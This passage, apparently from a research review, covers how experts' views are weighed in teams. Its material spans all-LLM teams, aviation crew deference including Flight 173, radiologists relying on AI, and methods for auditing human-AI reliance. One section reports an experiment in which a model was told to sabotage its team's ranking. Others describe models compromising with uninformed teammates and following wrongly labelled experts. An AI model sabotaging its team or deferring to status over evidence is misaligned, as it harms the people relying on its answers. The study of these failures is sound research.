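This measure accounts for only part of the groups' gains. The student trios' majority answers improved by 6.9 points, more than twice what choosing between answers by confidence could have achieved, so the students probably also gained from hearing each other's reasons. Across all 56 pairs and trios, the measure explained only about 9% of the variation in gains when the researchers used it to predict groups it had not been fitted on, so it would be a poor way to pick which two colleagues should work together.

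The comparison between people and models is also imprecise, because the settings used different questions and the mixed pairs used an older model than the all-AI groups. Students in the mixed pairs also chose which questions to discuss, and mostly chose ones they found hard. The evidence that discussion itself helped is strongest for the trios, because the researchers randomly assigned 30 other students to answer twice without talking, and their accuracy barely changed (76.6% and 77.3%). The mixed pairs had no such control group. In one mixed pair, a student gave up the right answer for a wrong one that the model had given with full confidence, and became more confident after switching.

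### Teams made only of language models

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, ICML, 2026) examined whether teams of language models make good use of their experts. In each team, four models first answered alone and then shared their answers. After four rounds of discussion, each answered again, and the majority answer counted as the team's.

The researchers used 100 questions from each of five standard AI tests, or benchmarks: MMLU Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (advanced science), SimpleQA (short factual questions), HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions from specialists) and MATH-500 (mathematics). The expert on each question was a model that had answered it correctly or, if none had, the model with the best overall score. The researchers compared teams that knew who the expert was with teams that did not.

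| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | At least one model right | Shortfall, expert unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% | 14.4% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| HLE | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% | 20.3% |

The shortfall measures how far a team scores below an ideal team that follows the right model on every question. On HLE, for example, the ideal team would score 47.5% and the real one scored 28%, so the shortfall is 19.5 / 47.5, or 41%. The shortfall ranged from 6.3% to 41.1% for teams that did not know who the expert was, and from about 4% to 24% for teams that were told. The paper's conclusion wrongly attributes the first range to teams that knew who the expert was.

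The ideal team is also a very demanding standard, because it gets credit for lucky guesses. If four models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time, but the team could not tell which answer was right. The teams came much closer to matching their best single member. When they did not know which member was the expert, they scored within two points of that member on four of the five benchmarks, a difference that chance could easily explain with 100 questions. They did clearly worse only on MATH-500.

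Teams with a named expert beat the best single model on four benchmarks and were half a point behind on MMLU Pro. This result is less impressive because the teams were told which model to follow on each question, which a real team would not know. But on every benchmark except MMLU Pro, naming the expert closed between 41% and 80% of the gap to the ideal team, which shows that much of the difficulty on these benchmarks was finding the right model.

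Teams that discussed the questions also scored higher than a majority vote taken without discussion. On HLE, the majority answer was right on 14% of the questions, half the score of the teams that held discussions. On the other four benchmarks, the teams that held discussions scored 2 to 7 points higher. So the models did often defer to a teammate with a better answer.

### Splitting the difference with an expert

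The same researchers found a larger problem in ranking tasks. In the moon-survival exercise, they gave one model the official experts' reasons for every item and compared each team's ranking with the official one. A team's error is the total number of places its items are from their official positions.

| Who made the ranking | Average error |
|---|---|
| One informed model alone | 15 |
| Four informed models together | 16 |
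| One informed and three uninformed models, expert unnamed | 25 |
| One informed and three uninformed models, expert named | 25 |

Pappu and colleagues found that four informed models did about as well as one, so discussion alone did not cause the errors. The errors appeared when the models knew different amounts, and naming the expert did not solve the problem. The result was similar in an exercise about survival at sea. In a task about choosing a student president, naming the expert helped somewhat, but the team still did much worse than the expert. The study did not include human teams, but in older experiments human groups did about as well as their best member once they knew who it was.

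Based on the transcripts, compromise is a plausible cause of the teams' errors. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. One teammate had wanted to rank the heater seventh, and after hearing the expert's reasons, another proposed eighth as a compromise. Teams that compromised more in this way fell further behind their expert, and teams that deferred more to the expert did better. These correlations were clear in two of the three tasks, but they do not prove that compromise caused the errors.

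Rankings make this kind of compromise easy because members can nearly always place an item between two proposed positions. A multiple-choice question has no answer halfway between B and D, so the members have to choose. This may be why the teams did better relative to their best member on the benchmarks. Members can also more often check the reasoning behind each other's answers to benchmark questions.

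The models treated the expert's view as one more piece of evidence, when they would have done better to adopt it in place of their own. Weighing views can work, as in the coin example, but the models seem to have given the uninformed views far too much weight.

Larger teams fell further behind their expert, possibly because models with similar training make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot cancel. Suppose every uninformed model ranks the heater six places too high and the expert ranks it correctly. If the team averages the rankings equally, a team of two places the heater three places too high, a team of four 4.5 places and a team of eight 5.25 places. Pappu and colleagues, who tested teams of these three sizes, suggest two other explanations: more members create more pressure to compromise, and large discussions are harder to coordinate.

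They also suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them compromise, but they did not test this. Most of their ranking experiments used small models from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

### Saboteurs and expert labels

Compromise also limits the damage a bad member can do. Pappu and colleagues gave one model the worst possible ranking and told it to worsen the team's performance, but the teams did almost as well as before. If one of four members puts an item eight places too low and all views count equally, the item moves only two places. The test was small, with three runs for each type of team, and the saboteur had no title or record to make it persuasive.

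A team that follows its expert more closely loses this protection. Pappu and colleagues used a program to search for the instructions that made teams perform best. In the moon exercise, the winning instructions told the models that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. The team's error fell from 23 to 17, compared with 14 for the expert alone. Because the models were told to copy, this result does not show that a model can judge how much an expert's opinion is worth. The instructions also work only if the right model is labeled as the expert, since a team would copy the worst ranking available if the label were on the saboteur.

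Models respond to expert labels even when the labels are wrong. In Barkett's film-rating experiment, a model often moved toward the ratings of a weaker partner labelled as the senior expert. A model can move toward a labelled expert's answer without fully adopting it, which fits the compromises in the ranking tasks. A label may therefore pull a team toward a bad answer without being enough to make it adopt a good one.

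### When an AI merges a team's views

Many teams will use an AI to summarise a meeting or combine written opinions before they use one as a full member. None of these experiments directly tested those uses, but a model that compromises as a team member may also produce a middle position when it writes up other people's views.

Suppose three generalists think a part has a 5% chance of failing and the one specialist thinks it is 40%. An AI that averages their views will report about 14%. Nobody on the team believes this number, and a manager who sees only the summary will not learn that the specialist disagrees. Averaging does more harm when there is no sensible compromise between the options. In the chest-pain case, "probably a heart attack, with some concern about blood pressure" fairly summarizes what most people in the room think, but it hides the fact that could save the patient's life.

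In Zercher and colleagues' task, whether Gamma wins depends on how the AI counts the facts in the three files. If it counts every mention of a strength or weakness, a fact that appears in all three files counts three times, while a fact that appears in only one counts once. Gamma then has nine strengths and nine weaknesses, while each rival has twelve strengths and six weaknesses, so a rival wins. If the AI counts each fact once, Gamma has seven strengths and three weaknesses and wins easily.

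An AI can help a team find an answer that no member could find alone if it lists each separate fact with the name of the person who supplied it. If it instead counts opinions or repeated points, it will tend to return the team's existing preference, which the team may mistake for a second opinion.

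## Field studies and accident records

People at work rarely write down what they thought before they heard a colleague's opinion, so there is little record of deference. Aviation is the main exception, because cockpit recorders preserve what crews said before an accident. The recordings include many cases in which nobody corrected a captain's mistake, though they rarely show whether the junior pilot had noticed it. Field studies in factories, hospitals and companies cover successes as well as failures, but they usually measure the final decision and not how people reached it.

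### United Airlines Flight 173

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 carrying 189 people was approaching Portland, Oregon. When the crew lowered the landing gear, they heard a loud thump, and only the nose wheel's green light came on. The captain decided to circle near the airport at 5,000 feet while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The checks showed that the main gear was down and locked. Its sudden drop had damaged the switch for the indicator light. About an hour after the crew lowered the gear, the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

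*United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) is the official report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. AVweb's *Close-Up* reprints the report with the time of each remark. The aircraft began circling at 17:12 with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute. The last column of the table shows the fuel the crew mentioned divided by that rate.

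| Time | What the crew said | Fuel left (pounds) | Fuel would last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:41 | The captain told the airline he would circle for another 15 or 20 minutes | 7,000 | 18:13 |
| 17:49 | The first officer asked about the fuel and the captain answered, "Five" | 5,000 | 18:12 |
| 17:57 | The first officer asked again and the flight engineer answered | 4,000 | 18:15 |
| 18:02 | The flight engineer said, "We got about three on the fuel and that's it" | 3,000 | 18:16 |

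Two engines failed at 18:13, and the aircraft came down about two minutes later. Anyone in the cockpit could have predicted this by dividing the remaining fuel by the burn rate, which was shown on gauges on the pilots' panel. The problem was therefore demonstrable, but nobody did the calculation aloud.

The clearest sign of deference came at about 17:50. The captain asked the flight engineer for the aircraft's landing weight, assuming they would fly another fifteen minutes and land with 3,000 or 4,000 pounds of fuel. The flight engineer replied, "Not enough," and said that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". He was right, as they would have had about 1,700 pounds left. Yet within half a minute he supplied a landing weight based on 3,000 pounds, and the captain then had him tell the airline that they would land with 4,000. He may have given up his own estimate for the captain's,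 or just filled in the card as the captain asked.

The first officer's behaviour is harder to interpret. He asked about the fuel three times but never said what the answers implied. At 18:01, about five nautical miles from the airport, he accepted an air traffic control instruction to turn away from it, which suggests that he had not grasped the danger either. He did not directly demand a landing until 18:08, after one engine had failed.

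The NTSB named the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond to his crew's remarks as the probable cause. It listed the other two men's conduct as a contributing factor, but left open whether they had failed to understand how serious the situation was or to get their concern across. It also noted that a captain's stature can put subtle pressure on a crew to agree with him. This captain had 27,638 flying hours, more than five times as many as his first officer. A captain may also take his crew's silence as confirmation that he is right, in which case their deference removes the check that would have shown him he was wrong.

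### What 37 accidents had in common

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers Flight 173 and 36 other accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. It identifies 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to notice or challenge someone else's error. Such failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents (84%).

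The 84% figure includes captains' failures to catch errors when the first officer was flying, so the share of accidents in which a junior pilot failed to challenge the captain may be lower. First officers accounted for 54 of the 70 failures, flight engineers for six and captains for ten. A junior crew member let an error pass in at least 21 accidents (57%), even if each of the captains' ten failures occurred in a separate accident where no junior crew member failed.

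Crews failed to challenge 28 of the 51 errors in tactical decisions, such as continuing a bad approach, but only 11 of the 73 errors of procedure, such as skipping a checklist item. Captains made 49 of the 51 tactical errors. The NTSB suggests that a first officer can point out a forgotten switch without argument, whereas questioning a decision may look like a challenge to the captain's authority. Timing is also a problem, because 20 of the 28 unchallenged tactical errors were failures to act. There was no obvious moment to object, and the first officer could keep hoping that the captain was about to act.

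Airlines try to replace some of these judgments with facts that crews can check. Their procedures set limits for speed, rate of descent and aircraft configuration at fixed points of an approach, and a crew outside the limits should break off and try again. The review nevertheless counted 16 failures to break off an approach, half of them on approaches outside such limits.

In more than 80% of the accidents, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. The two usually take turns on ordinary flights, so the captain should be flying about 50% of the time. Captains may take over on difficult flights, but the captain was also flying in 13 of the 15 accidents that the reviewers thought least affected by this kind of bias. If captains and first officers were equally likely to be flying, the captain would be flying in at least 13 of 15 accidents in about one sample in 270. The pattern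 fits the idea that captains correct first officers more readily than first officers correct captains. However, captains also decide more slowly when they are busy flying, and the NTSB drew no conclusion from the pattern.

These accident records do not show how often first officers stay silent on ordinary flights. Suppose captains make 1,000 serious errors, and first officers challenge 700 of them. If 1% of the challenged errors and 10% of the unchallenged ones end in an accident, 7 accidents will follow a challenge and 30 will follow silence. Investigators would find silence in 30 of 37 accidents, or 81%, although first officers had challenged 70% of the errors.

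The reviewers also could not tell whether a crew member had missed an error or had noticed it and said nothing, and only the silence of someone who noticed can be deference. Fatigue may also cause crew members to miss errors. Six crews in which both pilots had been awake for longer than usual made an average of 12.2 errors, compared with 8.7 for six well-rested crews, though most of the difference was in errors other than failures to challenge.

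### Training crews to speak up

After the Portland crash, the NTSB urged the US aviation regulator to have airlines teach captains to involve their crews in decisions and teach other crew members to be assertive. This training became known as crew resource management. By 1993, the regulator was recommending that it have three parts: classroom teaching, regular simulator flights with a full crew and video feedback, and reinforcement by the senior pilots who check other pilots' work. Crews learn to ask questions, argue for the course of action they think best and accept that this may cause conflict.

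If an airline trains first officers to see monitoring the captain as part of their job, a captain has less reason to hear a correction as disrespect. A first officer who stays silent out of politeness is also then failing to do the job.

The NTSB had reservations about how airlines put this training into practice. In 1994, the rules still did not require it. In a small union survey, three of eight large airlines did not give newly promoted first officers the simulator flights, although more than half of the first officers in the 37 accidents were in their first year in that role. Because a crew might fly so well in the simulator that nobody had a mistake to challenge, the agency suggested that the flying pilot make one on purpose.

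Evidence that the training works is weaker than the training's reputation suggests. Research by NASA and the regulator found that pilots' attitudes improved after an initial course but tended to return to their former level without regular practice. Attitudes also may not predict what a first officer will say to a captain at 500 feet. The 1994 review cites a fall in passenger deaths from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, but aircraft and air traffic control also changed over those years.

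GAO, the US government's audit office, later examined 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance had contributed to about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those cases the pilots had not applied the principles of crew resource management correctly. These figures don't show that the training failed, because they include no comparison with similar untrained crews and leave out crews that avoided an accident because of the training. A fairer test would randomly assign crews to training and count how often first officers catch a planted error in the simulator. The NTSB's proposed exercise would provide most of what such a test needs.

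### Expertise and influence in lasting teams

A captain usually has more experience than the first officer and also has formal command, so it is hard to tell from accident records whether a first officer deferred to expertise or obeyed rank. Bunderson (2003), in *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, could separate the two because he studied self-managing production teams at a large American high-technology company. He asked which attributes led people to see a colleague as an expert, and whether those attributes also predicted influence.

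In teams that had been together longer and shared decisions more widely, task-relevant attributes such as education and experience predicted perceived expertise better than gender and ethnicity did. In newer teams with more centralised decisions, gender and ethnicity were the better predictors, though these social categories have little bearing on the task. This pattern fits expectation states theory.

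Cockpit crews often resemble the second kind of team. Authority is centralised, and the captain and first officer were on their first day of flying together in 11 of the 15 accidents for which the NTSB had this information. The comparison is only suggestive, because Bunderson studied production workers and the NTSB does not report how often crews on safe flights are new to each other.

The attributes seemed to affect influence only by changing who looked competent. For example, if colleagues thought a man and a woman equally expert, gender gave neither of them extra influence. People in these teams seem to have deferred to a mistaken idea of who was good at the work, rather than to a social category as such. Washington University in St. Louis' *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues* (2004), a summary of the research, adds that formal leadership was a second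 source of influence, so a team leader could sway a decision even if nobody thought she knew most about it.

Teams also performed better when influence went to members with more relevant education and experience. This is a correlation, and good performance may partly explain why those members had influence. A team that performs well has more chances to see who is good at what, and managers may keep it together for longer. Bunderson's results show that some signs of expertise were more useful than others, but not that the teams had found their best member.

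### AI in the reading room

Radiologists have worked with computer advice for longer than most professions. Computer-aided detection, which preceded today's AI systems, marks suspicious spots on an X-ray for the radiologist to look at again. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a 2003 experiment in which 19 radiologists read breast X-rays from 120 women, 31 of whom had cancers that earlier screening had missed. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32% of readings without the software and 42% with it, but they also called back more healthy women for further tests, in 17% of readings without the software and 24% with it.

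The software's marks were a poor guide to which women had cancer. They appeared at the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 cases, and somewhere on the X-rays of 73 of the 89 healthy women. In ordinary screening, nearly all women are healthy, so the extra false alarms would far outnumber the extra cancers found. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues were optimistic about the technology in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), but acknowledged debate about whether it helped in practice.

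*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professional readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers with the software than without it. They may have looked less carefully where the software had made no mark, which would be an omission error.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, trainee radiologists rated breast X-rays on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, and then reassessed them with AI. The table shows their reasons for changing their ratings.

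| Reason | Changed the rating (216 readings) | Changed only their confidence (325 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| AI pointed out something they had overlooked | 37% | 6% |
| Trusted the AI over their own first judgment | 32% | 83% |
| Other or unclear | 31% | 11% |

In about a third of the changed ratings, the trainees said they had trusted the AI over their own judgment, which is close to the definition of deference. Their ratings matched those of an expert panel 46.6% of the time before they saw the AI's output and 47.6% afterwards, a difference well within chance. Changes that broke agreement with the panel must have nearly cancelled out those that created it. The AI had a much more one-sided effect on confidence. Most changes in confidence came from trust in the AI, and few came from anything new that the trainee had seen.

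Whether a reader should defer to the AI also depends on the reader and on what the AI reported. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a 2025 study from Singapore, counted how often each was right when readers and an AI disagreed. The table separates the cases the AI flagged from those it cleared.

| Reader | AI right when it raised an alarm and the reader did not | AI right when it gave the all-clear and the reader did not |
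|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 67% | 20% |
| Senior trainees | 72% | 28% |
| Junior trainees | 73% | 37% |

On these cases, even a consultant would have done well to accept the AI's alarms, and even a junior trainee should have kept her own alarm when the AI flagged nothing. A rule such as "juniors should defer to the AI" would not capture this. The exact figures would not apply to ordinary screening. Most of the readers' errors were missed cancers, so the set must have contained a much higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees. With a lower proportion, more of the AI's alarms would be false and more of its all-clears correct.

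Among the readers in Singapore, agreement with the AI rose slightly in all three groups after they saw its output, but none of the increases was statistically significant. In a laboratory study described in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists coped well with false alarms but were more likely to make errors when the AI wrongly reported an image as normal.

Tumour boards are meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a 2026 review of AI in these meetings, found that the AI and the board disagreed in roughly a quarter to more than a third of cases. Only one study in the review, by Birsin, recorded what the board did after a disagreement. When the board saw the disputed cases again with the AI's recommendation, it changed its own in about half of them, or about 15% of all cases. All the changes concerned further treatment after surgery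 for one stage of colon cancer. Some specialists may have changed their minds simply because they discussed a hard case twice, so it would be useful to compare these results with a second meeting without the AI.

Studies of routine practice are more realistic but reveal less about deference. In a US practice where one radiologist reads each image, Ambinder and colleagues compared 24,520 screenings after the introduction of an AI tool with 21,630 from earlier years and found no significant benefit (reported in AuntMinnie, *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*). In another real-world study, covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), an AI workflow improved the results of general radiologists but made no significant difference for breast specialists. Generalists may have gained because they had more to learn from the AI, or because they followed it more often.

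### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested AI on developing new products at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, a task with no right answer. In mid-2024, professionals spent a day on real problems from their own business units, and the company's leaders were to see the best proposals. The published paper covers 791 people, and the 2025 working paper covers 776. The researchers randomly assigned them to four conditions. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, and the AI tool was based on GPT-4. Expert evaluators who did not know the conditions scored the proposals.

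| Condition | People | Proposals | Quality compared with working alone without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | 154 | – |
| Pair, no AI | 230 | 115 | +0.24 |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | 155 | +0.37 |
| Pair, with AI | 252 | 126 | +0.39 |

People working alone with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. Pairs with AI produced work about 0.15 standard deviations higher in quality than pairs without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, and evaluators may have rated them higher partly because of their length. Laypeople in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments similarly found long explanations more convincing.

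Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions, such as a new material, and commercial staff tended to propose market-oriented ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical on average and covered a similar range. More technical proposals scored no better or worse than others, so the convergence apparently did not harm quality.

Proposals from pairs without AI usually leaned clearly one way or the other. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this as a sign that the more influential partner's view had prevailed. More of the proposals from pairs with AI fell in between, and the researchers conclude that AI reduced the dominance of one partner. The evidence is weak. On their measure of how far the proposals form two clusters, pairs without AI scored 0.564 and pairs with AI 0.482. The usual threshold for two clusters is about 0.556, the score of a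 flat distribution, so pairs without AI barely exceeded it.

Even if the clusters were real, the AI may have become the most influential team member. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. If both partners accept a balanced draft from the AI, the result looks like a fair compromise, although neither had to listen to the other. The AI's influence would also explain why specialists working alone converged even without a partner to dominate them. But someone who keeps the AI's wording may have supplied the ideas in her prompts and rejected several earlier drafts.

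Participants also chose one of five early ideas to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs using AI and 20% for a random choice. The gap between the best and worst ideas was similar in all conditions, so the AI users' worse choices can't be explained by their ideas being closer in quality. AI users may have known their ideas less well, or a human partner may have been more likely to object than the AI. But AI users were not generally overconfident, since they were about 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth.

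Procter & Gamble had an interest in the results. It employed four of the working paper's authors and had made gifts to Harvard Business School, where several of the others were based. Random assignment and blind evaluation limit how much this could affect the quality scores, but not how much it could affect the interpretation of what happened inside the teams. The published analysis treats each pair as a single unit, but the researchers saved every prompt and transcribed the pairs' conversations, so they may be able to check how often specialists deferred to their partners or to the AI on questions in their own field.

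## Designing and checking a team that includes an AI assistant

A team that wants to know whether an AI assistant improves its decisions has to record people's answers before they see the AI's, then check which answer was right when the two differed. In pooled experiments, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Researchers have tested several ways to close that gap, but few have measured the accuracy of a whole working team. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice lowered accuracy in both of the medical studies that compared it with showing the advice from the start.

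### Auditing disagreements

Suppose Dr Adams answers yes-or-no questions alone, then sees an AI's answer and makes a final decision. They disagree on 100 cases. Since there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 70 cases and Dr Adams in 30. She switches to the AI's answer in 63 of the 70 cases where it is right, and keeps her own in 6 of the 30 where she is right. Her final answers are right in 69 of the 100 cases, one fewer than the AI alone.

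Dr Brown has the same 100 disagreements, but she switches in 60 of the 70 cases where the advice is right and keeps her answer in 18 of the 30 where it is wrong, so she gets 78 right. She accepts slightly less good advice than Dr Adams and rejects three times as much bad advice.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates in 2022 that capture the difference. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the right answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

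| | Dr Adams | Dr Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 63/70 = 90% | 60/70 = 86% |
| Relative self-reliance | 6/30 = 20% | 18/30 = 60% |
| Right final answers | 69 | 78 |
| Final answers that match the AI's | 87 | 72 |

Overall agreement with the AI doesn't show this. If both doctors had also agreed with the AI from the start on another 300 cases, their final agreement across all 400 cases would be 97% for Dr Adams and 93% for Dr Brown. A manager who saw only those figures might think Dr Adams worked slightly better with the AI. Agreement also doesn't show which advice a doctor follows. Someone who followed the AI in a random 72 of the 100 disagreements would agree with it as often as Dr Brown does, but would be right in only about 59 of the 100.

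On yes-or-no questions, a doctor and an AI together get more cases right than the AI alone only if the doctor is right more than half the time when she overrules it. Each time she overrules right advice, the pair loses a case that the AI alone would have got right, and each time she overrules wrong advice, the pair gains one. Dr Adams is right in 6 of the 13 cases where she overrules the AI and Dr Brown in 18 of 28, so only Dr Brown's pair beats the AI.

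The audit takes longer when the AI is accurate, because it relies on cases in which the doctor is right and the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the doctor is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, only about 4% of cases are of this kind, so collecting 30 would take about 700 patients. Even 30 cases give an imprecise estimate, since Dr Adams's 6 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 10% to 37%. A hospital could collect these cases faster by planting wrong advice in training exercises, much as the NTSB suggested that pilots make deliberate mistakes in the simulator, although doctors who expect planted errors may be unusually careful.

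The audit also works only for questions with right answers. On matters of judgment, a team can only measure how far the AI moves people. The trial of assigned leanings did this by randomising which option the agent favoured.

### What agreement missed in four medical studies

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) applied a set of influence measures to four studies of diagnosis. They report 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, though the samples they describe add up to 314 people. The clinicians answered each case, saw the advice of an AI that was right 70% to 80% of the time, and answered again.

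The influence index is the chance-corrected agreement between the clinicians' final answers and the AI's, minus the same figure for the clinicians' first answers. Zero means the advice brought clinicians no closer to the AI's answers overall.

| Measure | Knee MRI | Spine X-ray | ECG | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI's | 71% | 72% | 79% | 81% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
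| Cases where the clinician switched to the AI's answer | 3% | 19% | 10% | 7% |
| Odds of rejecting right advice, relative to accepting it | 6.94 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.90 |
| Odds of following wrong advice, relative to resisting it | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Final agreement was almost the same for MRI and X-ray, but the AI had no net influence on the radiologists reading MRI scans and considerable influence on the orthopaedists reading X-rays. Based on the odds, radiologists who had been wrong adopted the AI's right answer about one time in seven, and orthopaedists who had been wrong did so about four times in five.

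In all four studies, clinicians who started with the right answer usually kept it when the advice was wrong. In the MRI and endoscopy studies, under-reliance was the larger problem. The advice was mostly a diagnosis or a mark on the image, which may be easier to resist than arguments from a chatbot. The X-ray figures come from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so they could easily differ with another group.

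Campagner and colleagues also propose a single score for "appropriate influence", which is harder to interpret. When the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as a success only if the clinician's confidence then rises, so a radiologist who is rightly certain from the beginning lowers the score. The score was negative in three of the four studies, even though in all four the clinicians made fewer errors after seeing the advice. The two reliance rates would be more useful for most teams.

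### Whether the pair beats its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

Much depended on who was better. If people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. If the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One of the experiments used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

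| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Egocentric discounting may also contribute, since favouring one's own answer does little harm when that answer is usually better. But discounting alone would not have raised people's accuracy from 81% to 90% on the bird task. They must have recognised many of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong.

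Neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its answer made a significant difference. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone, so the losses might have been disappearing by then.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers. As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 figure, so the shortfall may not have changed.

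The combination did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 review had found no significant effect of dividing the work, but only three of its experiments fixed the division in advance. The newer finding is exploratory, and studies that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Results varied so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts how any particular team will do.

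Similarly, in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found what they described as preliminary evidence that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

It can make sense to keep a person and an AI working together even when the pair performs worse than the better of the two would alone. A team that has never compared them doesn't know which is better, and the law or the hospital may require a person to decide. But if an audit shows that people are usually wrong when they overrule the AI, their involvement is probably lowering accuracy on those cases.

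### Competence by type of case

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes it as simulating a panel of clinical experts. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

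These results imply that when a generalist and such a system disagree and only one of them is right, it is the AI about 90% of the time on the journal cases and 82% of the time on the emergency cases, assuming their errors are independent. To justify overruling the AI, the generalist would therefore need evidence that it lacked.

The results are a weaker guide for a specialist. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, relays TechCrunch's objection that the physicians in the comparison were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals would give cases this hard to specialists or a team. The cases were also simulated, whereas on a ward somebody has to take measurements, such as the blood pressure in both arms, before any system can use them.

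A model that is strong overall can still be weak at particular visual tasks. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11, but Qwen-3.8-Max beat it on colour perception. Models scored only 4.6% to 27.5% on counting. A laboratory that let an assistant with excellent overall scores count cells on a slide could get very inaccurate counts.

People's accuracy also varies with the kind of question. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment, people correctly answered 87% of questions about relative position, such as which object is closer, and 71% of questions that involve a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another. GPT-6 Astra scored 94% and 86%, so its lead was larger on the threshold questions. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

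Overall accuracy can therefore point a team to the wrong policy. In this invented example, the AI is better overall but worse on unusual cases:

| Type of case | Number | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 76 | 60 |
| Unusual | 20 | 9 | 15 |
| All | 100 | 85 | 75 |

A team that always follows the AI gets 85 right. If it follows the AI on routine cases and the doctor on unusual ones, it gets 91. This works only if the team can recognise an unusual case before it knows the answer. The team can divide cases by whether the AI raised an alarm or gave the all-clear, as in the Singapore study of breast X-rays, but it can't set aside the cases that confuse the AI unless something visible marks them. The team should also choose the groups of cases before it looks at the results, because with enough small groups, the AI will look bad in one of them by chance.

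### Which measures have experimental support

Some of the measures below are based on experiments with people and AI. Others extend findings about human groups or combine results from separate studies.

| Measure | Kind of evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| People answer before the AI | Experiments, with mixed results | People may cling to their first answer |
| A second reader settles disagreements | Simulation with real clinicians' answers | Extra readings; can do worse than the AI alone |
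| Showing the AI's confidence | Experiment | Useless or harmful if the confidence is uninformative |
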